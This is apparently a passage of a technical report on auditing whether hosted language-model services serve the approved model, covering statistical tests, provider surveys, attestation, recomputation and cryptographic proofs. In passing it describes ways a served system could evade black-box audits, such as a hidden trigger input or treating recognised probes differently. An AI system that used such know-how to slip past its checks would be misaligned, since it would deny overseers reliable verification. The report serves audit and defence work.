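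$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Answers from the approved model at temperature $T$ score about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the approved model assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to three candidate tokens. The expected surprisal is about 0.83 per token. If another model picks the three candidates equally often, the average surprisal rises to 1.41 per token, and the answer scores about 4.8.

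The examiner fits one temperature by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects every answer. A few substitute answers cannot move the fit far. In one set of tests, a 10% substitution rate raised the average fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

The examiner counts the answers that still score above 3. Under the usual normal approximation, only about one answer in 740 from the approved model should score that high.

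The examiner runs the approved model locally in every authorised configuration and simulates many honest audits in each. For each configuration, the examiner finds the number of odd answers that only 5% of honest audits exceed. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold. With 16 to 19 authorised configurations, the thresholds were between five and eight odd answers out of 200.

Fitting the temperature keeps the threshold low. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1 instead, the threshold had to cover every permitted temperature, and the test's power fell to zero in three of the four conditions they tested.

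Across 26 services that offered one of two open-weight models under ordinary conditions, the method's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. In the 16 substitution cases mentioned earlier, with 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, the median power was 0.99. In the one case with zero power, the substitute was the approved model's previous release, which ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers. Doubling the number of requests did not help. When another company hosted the same release, the power was 0.69, so the way a provider serves a substitute can affect detection as much as which model it is.

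The authors work for TokenRhythm Technologies and ran the evaluation themselves. They fixed the thresholds before scoring any answers from real services, which made it harder to choose favourable ones. But they classified services as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of whether each service obeyed the temperature setting. If one of these services was secretly using a substitute model, its low flag rate means the test failed to detect the substitution.

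Validity also depends on the list containing the right configurations. Removing the five configurations with penalties raised the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service to 26.9% on short answers. Another service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but this did not cover the service's different prompt.

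### CertClaim: one deployment must explain everything

*CertClaim* (November 2026) has the provider claim to serve a certain model in one of a fixed set of authorised configurations. For Qwen3.5-27B, the nine configurations were the default, one preset with reasoning and two without, two added system prompts, two versions with 8-bit weights, and one that added notes about the user's project to every request.

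The examiner first has the approved model do coding tasks in each configuration, then gives similar tasks to the service. Some of the evidence comes from how the agent works, such as the order in which it inspects, edits and tests files, or how many calls it makes. For models with public weights, the examiner also measures how likely the approved model would be to write the text the service produced. The examiner also sends separate probes, including a version of the rank test.

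For each configuration, the examiner shuffles the service's results with the reference results to see how large a difference chance can produce. This gives one p-value for the agent's behaviour and one for each type of separate probe. Let $p_{c,j}$ be the $j$-th of these $k$ p-values for configuration $c$. The service fails if

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \min\left\{1,\ k\,\min_j p_{c,j}\right\} \le 0.05$$

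Multiplying by $k$ compensates for the higher chance of a false alarm when there are several kinds of evidence. The service passes if at least one authorised configuration is compatible with all the evidence.

Suppose a provider serves a compressed copy, and the examiner obtains these p-values:

| Authorised configuration | Agent's behaviour | Rank test | Smaller value, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
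| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.004, so *CertClaim* flags the service. Its behaviour fits only one configuration and the rank test fits only the other, and no honest service could be in both. If the examiner instead matched each kind of evidence separately to the configuration it fits best, the service would pass, with p-values of 0.60 and 0.40. In Lu and colleagues' tests, they served a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration. *CertClaim*'s rule flagged the copy in every audit, while matching the evidence separately flagged it in two thirds of them.

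Across eight models and 18 experimental settings, *CertClaim* had an average AUC of 0.992, while none of the six earlier methods exceeded 0.77. Part of this advantage comes from the list, since the earlier methods used a single reference. When Lu and colleagues gave those methods the same list, most of the false accusations disappeared, but each method still missed some substitutes. The kernel test, for example, was worse than chance at detecting the copy of Qwen3.5-27B that no longer refused harmful requests.

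*CertClaim* also missed some substitutes, mostly blends of one model with its predecessor. When the predecessor made up a quarter of the blend or less, the change in behaviour was smaller than the changes that the list allowed.

The guarantee against false accusations holds only if an honest service stays in one configuration for the whole audit. A service that switches reasoning on and off between requests would need its switching rule added to the list of authorised configurations. The reference runs must also come from the approved model. For the five closed models, Lu and colleagues relied on a commercial gateway's labels, and they describe the developer's own service as the natural reference. That reference suits a customer checking a reseller, but a regulator checking the developer would need reference runs from the time of approval, in every authorised configuration.

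### Keeping the list short

An approval should list only the configurations the provider needs. Each extra entry requires another reference sample and may resemble a substitute that the test would otherwise catch. Leaving out a configuration the provider uses also causes problems, as it did for the services with penalties and added prompts, so the provider should disclose its actual settings before the examiner collects any reference samples. Each entry should be exact and include the full text of any system prompt.

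A range such as "any temperature between 0.7 and 1" contains infinitely many configurations, so an examiner can't collect references for all of them. Lu and colleagues show that the examiner can collect references at closely spaced values instead. The possible increase in the false-alarm rate is proportional to the spacing and also grows with the length of the audit. Permitting only one or two specific temperatures is simpler.

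The examiner can sometimes shorten the list of configurations for a particular audit. If a service bills customers for hidden reasoning, the examiner can drop every configuration without reasoning. Lu and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the protection against false accusations, provided that each configuration always shows the same visible sign, such as the charge for reasoning. A regulator could also require separate names for configurations that behave very differently, such as the same model with and without reasoning. The examiner could then test each name against its own short list.

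## Testing live services and renewing the certificate

Since 2024, researchers have run many of these tests on commercial services. Every survey described below found services that differed from the advertised model or appeared to change without notice. A service that passes can change the next day, so an approval needs a procedure for retesting and a way to limit false alarms from repeated tests.

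### Companies that host other developers' models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves one model, and each of these offered one of four Llama models. Meta has published the weights of these models, so the researchers could produce the reference sample themselves. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples, and an endpoint failed if at least half of the repeats rejected it.

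Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, while chance alone would cause less than one failure on average. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, but the team says it told no provider about the work before publishing it. The results are more than two years old and describe the services only as they were that summer.

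It takes repeated comparisons to show when a service changed. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no independent record of real changes, so they used strict criteria. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24 and counted a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

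| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
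| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Many of these rates are based on very few events. Even OpenAI's observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed a cause. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so publishing the weights does not guarantee a stable service.

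In their study of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input for 78% of them. This figure measures how widely the method can work, not how many services changed. To monitor for changes, they queried 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. They found eight shifts, counting only those that lasted at least four days, and one cause was confirmed.

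One of the eight shifts matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers who kept using the old name received answers from a different model. Two other shifts affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts while Together AI was replacing that model. The researchers suggested that those hosts had replaced it too, but could not confirm it.

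### Resellers

The largest gaps come from companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer them and do not document where they send requests. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

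The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, and another three (12.50%) gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each reseller. In safety tests, some resellers' models scored as less harmful than the official ones, and others as nearly twice as harmful. A researcher who measured a model's safety through a reseller could therefore publish a result that does not apply to the named model.

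Zhang and colleagues point out that a fingerprint matching another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that it cannot show what the operator intended. They also do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

Fang and colleagues used their questions about obscure facts to test 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms. They flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test could easily flag one or two endpoints even if all 28 served the advertised model. Stronger evidence comes from seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. We would expect this pattern if some sellers were substituting other models to save money, but the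 researchers treat their flags as reasons to investigate further.

### Changes that nobody intended

A provider can also fail a test by accident. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and on 31 August the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

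Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality*, states that the company never intentionally degrades quality because of demand or other factors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the symptoms at first looked like normal variation. A black-box test in early August would also have struggled to tell them apart from normal variation. When a bug affects 0.8% of requests, an examiner needs to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of receiving even one affected answer, and must then recognise it. An examiner who tested on the 15th of each month would have tested in August while the rate was still at its low initial level, and in September after Anthropic had deployed its main fixes.

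A test that flagged Sonnet 4 on 31 August would have been correct, even though Anthropic had not decided to replace the model. An examiner should therefore report that the served system differs from the approved one, and leave intent to investigators with access to the provider's records.

### When the audited finding survives a change

A detected change does not necessarily alter the property that the auditor measured. Sensitive tests detect small shifts in probability anywhere in the model, while an audit usually concerns one kind of answer. Chauvin and colleagues detected 11 changes at Chutes, one of which altered the reported tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming tasks, the distance between two providers' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in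 the difference in their accuracy.

Facchini tracked one audited property over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Only one model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under its original name. For that model, founders from elite universities initially received 0.47 standard deviations more investment than other founders. The gap was 0.37 a year later and 0.38 after another five weeks, which suggests that the initial drop was more than ordinary variation between runs.

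This drop is statistically significant if each request counts as a separate observation, but not if each of the 36 founder names does. The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country, gave a p-value of 0.005.

Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs, which covered models from five providers and the successors of the retired models. An audit report stating that the model favours such founders would still have been true after a year, but one giving the size of the effect would have been out of date. Effects can also change much faster. The gap for Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the model's name stayed the same.

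### When to retest and what an alarm should trigger

Facchini recommends that regulators require a new audit whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and require providers to announce changes. Providers currently give between zero and six months' notice. A provider cannot announce a bug it has not noticed, so the examiner also needs the hourly check described earlier and a fuller comparison with the authorised deployments at regular intervals, such as once a month.

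After an alarm, the examiner can proceed as follows:

1. Save the answers that caused the alarm, with their times, the account used and the model name that the service reported.
2. Collect a fresh sample and calculate the result from the new answers alone.
3. If the difference persists, compare the service with every authorised deployment and ask the provider for an explanation.
4. If no authorised deployment fits, repeat the audit's own measurement, such as the refusal rate on dangerous requests.
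5. Suspend the certificate if the audited property has worsened beyond the tolerance. If it has not, the regulator can decide whether to authorise the new configuration, with a new reference sample.

The fresh sample is needed because the first may have looked unusual only by chance. An hourly check with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about nine false alarms a year. If each one triggers an independent second test with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second test will confirm a false alarm only about once in 11 years. The second test also misses some real changes, so it should use more probes than the first.

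A clean second sample does not prove that the first alarm was false. The provider may have repaired a fault in the meantime, or the fault may affect only some requests. The examiner should record the result as inconclusive and test more often for a while.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Repetition causes the same problem for the monthly comparison. If an honest provider takes twelve independent tests in a year, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is

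$$1-(1-0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46$$

Tests that use the same reference sample are not fully independent. If that sample is unrepresentative, an honest service can fail month after month, and collecting new answers from the service will not correct the error. An examiner who still has access to the approved model should therefore also collect new reference answers before accusing the service.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. If each of the year's 12 tests has a false-alarm rate of $0.05/12$, or about 0.42%, the probability of any false alarm that year is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold requires about 75% more probes per test to keep the power at 80%.

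This works only if the examiner fixes the number of tests in advance. Many examiners would rather look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the false-alarm rate because each look is another chance to cross the threshold. Ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample raise the rate from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests allow the examiner to look after every answer. One kind keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer $y_i$, the examiner multiplies the score by the answer's probability under a suspected substitute, $P_B$, divided by its probability under the approved model, $P_A$:

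$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_B(y_i)}{P_A(y_i)}$$

Suppose the approved model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the substitute 65%. Each "yes" multiplies the score by $0.65/0.50 = 1.3$, and each "no" by $0.35/0.50 = 0.7$. With the approved model, the two are equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

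$$\Pr\left(M_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

An examiner who flags the service when the score reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. If the service uses the substitute, the score reaches 20 after about 70 answers on average. If there are several authorised deployments, the examiner keeps a separate score against each and flags the service only when every score has reached 20.

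This score can be slow to detect a late change, because it usually falls close to zero during a long period of honest service and may then need hundreds of answers to recover. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and Chauvin and colleagues suggest for future work, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this method, false alarms will eventually occur, and the examiner can control only how often. In the example, with a threshold of 10,000, the chart averages at least 10,000 answers between false alarms and detects the substitute after about 200.

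### Certifying a declared update

When a provider announces an update, testers already know that the model will change, but they still need to find out whether it has become worse. A test that finds no decline is weak evidence that the model is as good as before, because the test may have been too small or too narrow. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool's system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal tests had found no decline, according to InfoQ (2026). Broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.

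Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, offers a method that certifies an upper limit on the decline. It runs the old and new models on the same requests. Let $\Delta$ be the new model's error rate minus the old one's, and let $\rho$ be the share of requests on which their answers differ. Where the two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements can change the error rate:

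$$|\Delta| \le \rho$$

Suppose the regulator tolerates an increase in errors of less than one percentage point. If the models disagree on less than 1% of requests, the update is within the tolerance, even if the examiner does not know which answers were correct. The examiner can establish this from ordinary traffic by tracking a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate $\rho$, which is a range recalculated after each request that has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test. The examiner can therefore stop as soon as the upper end of the range falls below 1%.

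If the models disagree more often, people check a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the models disagree on 400 of 10,000 requests, and reviewers check each disagreement with a probability of one half, which gives them 200 cases. In 90 of these only the new model is wrong, in 70 only the old one is, and in 40 both are. The estimated increase in errors is

$$\frac{(90-70)/0.5}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

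An ordinary 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A confidence sequence is wider because it has to stay valid whenever the examiner stops testing, so the examiner would probably need more data. The method certifies the update once the upper end of the range is below the tolerance, and reports a regression once the lower end is above zero.

Balachandran proves that the number of answers people need to check is roughly proportional to $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Checking a random sample of all requests takes about $1/\rho$ times as many. In experiments on 785 pairs of models, the method certified 56% of the harmless updates without anyone checking answers. When people did have to check, they checked a median of 327 answers, compared with 2,906 for random sampling. The method detected 98.6% of the real regressions and raised no false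 alarms. One of the updates simplified a classifier's weights to save computing, much as quantization does, but reduced its accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

The guarantee applies when an answer's score depends only on the answer and the correct label. A safety filter that allows or blocks each request meets this condition, but open-ended text that a judge has to grade does not. The largest language models tested had 1.4 billion parameters and performed a classification task. The provider also has to keep the old model running beside the new one, which an outside examiner can rarely arrange alone.

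The kinds of requests users send must also stay fairly stable. In simulations where they shifted in sudden bursts, the ranges missed the true value about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Regularly restarting the calculation on recent traffic reduced this to 6.5%.

For an unlimited series of updates, Balachandran divides one error budget into shares that shrink with the square of the update's number. If the budget is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the twelfth 0.02%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any false verdict in the whole series stays within 5%. Later updates need more data, but the amount grows slowly.

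Each test compares an update only with the version before it, so small permitted declines can still add up, as they can under a change control plan. Certifying each new version against the originally approved model as well requires the provider to keep that model usable for as long as the certificate is valid.

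## What a passed black-box test cannot show, and what other evidence adds

A service can pass every black-box test and still differ from the approved model on an input that nobody sent. Better probes do not remove this limit, which applies only to claims about all inputs. A passed test can still put an upper bound on how often ordinary users would encounter a difference. To establish more than this, an examiner needs evidence from the provider's servers or a copy of the approved weights.

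### Why no set of probes can prove equality

Suppose an examiner sends $n$ probes. Take any input $x^*$ that is not among them, and imagine a system B that behaves exactly like the approved model A except on that input:

$$P_B(y \mid x) = P_A(y \mid x)\ \text{ for all } x \neq x^*, \qquad P_B(\cdot \mid x^*) \neq P_A(\cdot \mid x^*)$$

A and B produce any given set of answers to the $n$ probes with the same probability, so they pass equally often under any rule the examiner uses to turn answers into a verdict. A rule that flags A at most 5% of the time also flags B at most 5% of the time.

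The examiner could draw the probes at random, or choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, so that nobody can name an unsent input in advance. This helps very little. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs. When the examiner tests A, each input has some chance of being among the probes, and these chances add up to at most $n$. At least one input therefore has a chance of $n/N$ or less. For a system that differs from A only on that input,

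$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \frac{n}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate.

System B could have ordinary weights, because the served system also includes filters and routing, and any layer that reacts to one particular input could produce B's behavior. The W-method avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on the number of states, which excludes most systems like B from the fault domain.

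For a concrete case, suppose the served system departs from the approved model only when a text contains one particular sequence of four tokens. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible triggers is

$$128{,}256^4 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{20}$$

An examiner who tried a million four-token sequences every second would need about 8.6 million years to try them all. Long probes help because each contains many four-token sequences. But each extra token completes only one new sequence, so the examiner would still have to send at least $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $270 trillion. A more realistic test of a billion probes, each with 1,000 random tokens, has about a 1 in 270 million chance of including the trigger.

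A 2022 theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ in ways that no efficient black-box test will find.

### What a pass does establish

The proof allows B to differ on a rare input, but a system that differs often will usually fail. A service that visibly differs on 1% of ordinary requests has only about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 random ones, by the $(1-\delta)^n$ bound. The same holds if the difference comes from a trigger that users happen to type in one request out of 100. Random sampling will miss a trigger that nobody types by accident, but ordinary users will not encounter it either.

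A passed test is good evidence that a provider isn't cutting costs by substituting a cheaper model, since the provider would have to do so on many requests to save much money. It is poor evidence against a fault that would matter even if it happened only once. For a service with a billion requests a day, a difference on one request in a million affects 1,000 requests daily, and the examiner needs about 3 million probes, all showing no difference, to rule out a difference that common.

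The bound also applies only to the conditions the examiner tested. Ristea and Mavroudis list several ordinary reasons why one model name can lead to different systems, including staged rollouts, experiments on a share of users, versions for particular jurisdictions and policies for particular accounts. An examiner who sends 299 probes from one account in France learns nothing about a version that only customers in Brazil receive. The examiner could test that version by sending 299 probes from Brazil, but even ten times as many from the French account would not reach it.

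The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose an examiner tests a service in 59 randomly chosen hours of a year, using a test that always detects a different system if one is running. If every result is a match, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that a different system was running for less than 5% of the year, or about 440 hours. If all 59 tests took place in one week, they would support a claim about that week only.

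Cai and colleagues warn that a provider may also treat probes that it recognises differently from ordinary requests.

### What unannounced probes restore

An examiner can respond by sending unannounced probes that resemble ordinary traffic, with prompts drawn from the same distribution as users' requests and sent from typical accounts and locations at typical times. If the provider cannot tell probes from users' requests, any rule that sends 1% of users' requests to another model also sends about 1% of the probes there. The results are then representative of what users receive, and the usual bound applies again.

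Keeping the probes secret makes it harder for others to repeat the test. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore propose two sets of probes. Anyone can use the public set, while the examiner keeps the other private and replaces it over time. If a service still matches on the public probes but no longer matches on the private ones, the provider has probably adapted to the public set.

Unannounced probes take more work than a single scripted check because the examiner needs several accounts and a supply of realistic prompts. They are also less sensitive to small changes, because ordinary prompts reveal less about them than border inputs do. Unannounced probes restore only the bound on frequency, so a trigger that appears in none of them remains undetected, however natural they look.

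### A hash of the weights

The simplest evidence from inside the provider's servers is a hash. At approval, the auditor records the hash of the weight file. An inspector later visits the provider and compares the recorded hash with that of the file on the servers. A match means the files are identical, provided nobody can construct two different files with the same hash, which is a safe assumption in practice for modern hash functions.

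A computer that reads two gigabytes per second can do the calculation on a 400-gigabyte file in under four minutes. A match also covers inputs that no probe reached, because two copies of the same weights cannot behave differently on a secret trigger unless another layer of the deployed system causes the difference.

However, the comparison shows only which file is on the disk, and the server may be using a different file to answer users. It also covers only the servers the inspector visited, on the day of the visit. The main difficulty is therefore access, which a regulator may have the legal power to demand but a customer usually does not.

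A hash cannot measure similarity either, so the approval record needs a separate entry for each compressed copy that the provider may serve.

The hash covers only the weights and their number format in the file, not the system prompt, filters, sampling settings, routing, tools or serving software. An auditor can also hash some of these, such as the system prompt. For programs, Ristea and Mavroudis point to reproducible builds, which ensure that the same source code always produces exactly the same program file. An inspector can then check that the program on the server came from the source code the auditor read. These checks do not work for material that changes constantly, such as the web pages a model searches.

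### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation connects the hash to the answers. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the process, which works as follows:

1. When the system starts, the provider commits to the weights and the serving configuration.
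2. The hardware issues a signed report that links this configuration to a signing key.
3. The protected software signs each answer with that key.
4. The user or examiner checks the signature on the answer, then checks that the configuration in the report is one that the auditor approved.

The last comparison matters because a valid report can describe the wrong model. If the comparison succeeds, the examiner knows which configuration produced that answer without seeing the weights. Any change to the configuration produces a different report, even one that no black-box test would detect. Because every answer is signed, attestation also protects a user who happens to type a rare trigger or who lives in a region where the examiner never tested.

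Attestation requires trust in other parties. Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the provider sets up the protected environment correctly, and note that the method fails against a provider who controls the whole attestation system. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that users have to trust the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and the chip's ability to keep its secrets from leaking. It also notes that attestation ties a provider to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

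Attestation mainly requires suitable hardware, engineering work and a key management system, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI services at commercial scale. They consider attestation most suitable for regulatory decisions, where providers have a reason to cooperate, with black-box tests used for continuous monitoring between those decisions.

An attestation report covers only what the hardware measured. It does not cover a filter that runs on another machine or an outside search engine that the model consults. If a router sends a request to an unprotected server, the answer comes back without a valid signature, so only users whose software checks signatures can detect the problem.

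### Recomputing sampled answers

An examiner with a copy of the approved weights can recompute some of the service's answers. This is difficult when the model picks tokens at random, but an examiner who knows the random number generator's seed can reproduce the picks.

The method in *DiFR* relies on this. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the score $z_i$ of each token and taking the highest total. The verifier repeats the calculation with the same seed. If the verifier's choice is $v$ and the service returned $s$, the evidence of a difference is the gap

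$$\Delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_s + T g_s)$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 1.3 and 0.2. The totals are 2.1, 2.3 and 0.2, so the verifier expects the second token. The gap is zero if the service returned that token, 0.2 if it returned the first, and 2.1 if it returned the third. Rounding differences between chips can swap two tokens whose totals are nearly tied, but rarely produce a large gap.

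With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. *DiFR* could distinguish 4-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output and detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand. The rank test, which does not use the seed, missed most 8-bit compression.

Some small changes were still hard to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model, normal variation between chip types hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The basic method detected this change reliably only when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

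The verifier can use fewer tokens if the provider also saves a record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations for those tokens. The verifier runs the same text through the approved model and compares its activations with the record.

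*TOPLOC*'s main check counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that records which powers of two it lies between. When an honest provider and the verifier used different chips or software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the researchers added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 did. With the limit set at 38, the check caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests without a false alarm. The researchers expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and 8-bit number formats gave only a small margin. *DiFR* compresses the activations differently and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with 25% to 75% less data than *TOPLOC*.

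Saved activations show that the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Checking tokens against a shared seed provides evidence that it did, so *DiFR* recommends using both methods in critical applications.

The verifier needs little computing power, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. Getting access is harder, because the verifier needs the weights, the complete prompt (including any hidden instructions) and the seed. A customer of a company that keeps its weights secret has none of these. A regulator could require the company to deposit a copy of the weights with a trusted third party, which would have to protect a very valuable file from theft.

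Unlike probing, recomputation lets the auditor choose which answers to check after the provider has served them. If the provider has to keep records of real requests, the auditor can sample from those records and needs no probes. However, the records have to be complete and genuine, and the auditor would be reading users' conversations.

The evidence covers the weights, precision, system prompt and sampling settings for the answers in the sample. It does not cover safety filters that act before or after the model, or requests that the provider sent elsewhere and left out of the records. If the model used tools, the verifier also needs their exact outputs. *DiFR* did not test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

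### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of a model's private reasoning alongside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a secret mark in these summaries. Before deployment, the auditor chooses a secret set of words for each approved model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts the secret words in the summaries. If a typical summary from the approved model contains 80 of them, with a standard deviation of 6, a summary with 50 is five standard deviations too low.

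After the initial set-up, the auditor needs only the published text and the secret key. But the provider has to cooperate by running the add-on, and the result is evidence only about the summary. If one system writes the summary and another writes the answer, the watermark cannot show which model produced the answer.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A verifier who uses a cryptographic proof doesn't need the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. At approval, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them as a hash would. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer from a given prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

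Such a proof can be much quicker to check than the original calculation, because the verifier tests random combinations of many steps at once. A simple example is checking that two matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$, which is about one in two billion when $p$ is about two billion.

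These systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, while commercial models use rounded numbers whose sums depend on the order of addition. Most of the systems therefore prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Converting two Qwen3 models changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points. An approval based on such proofs should name the whole-number version as an authorised deployment, and the auditor should test that version.

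Proving an inference has become much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's method takes 92.5 seconds on a single chip for a 4,096-token text and a model more than four times as large, and costs 6.4 cents. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic that handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token.

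| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Solberg's | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Song's | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one response | 8 MiB | Yes |

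The systems also prove different things. Solberg's proof covers every token of the answer, the random sampling, and where the answer stops. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so it is meant for models with public weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default each proof checks only one token, and it does not check random sampling.

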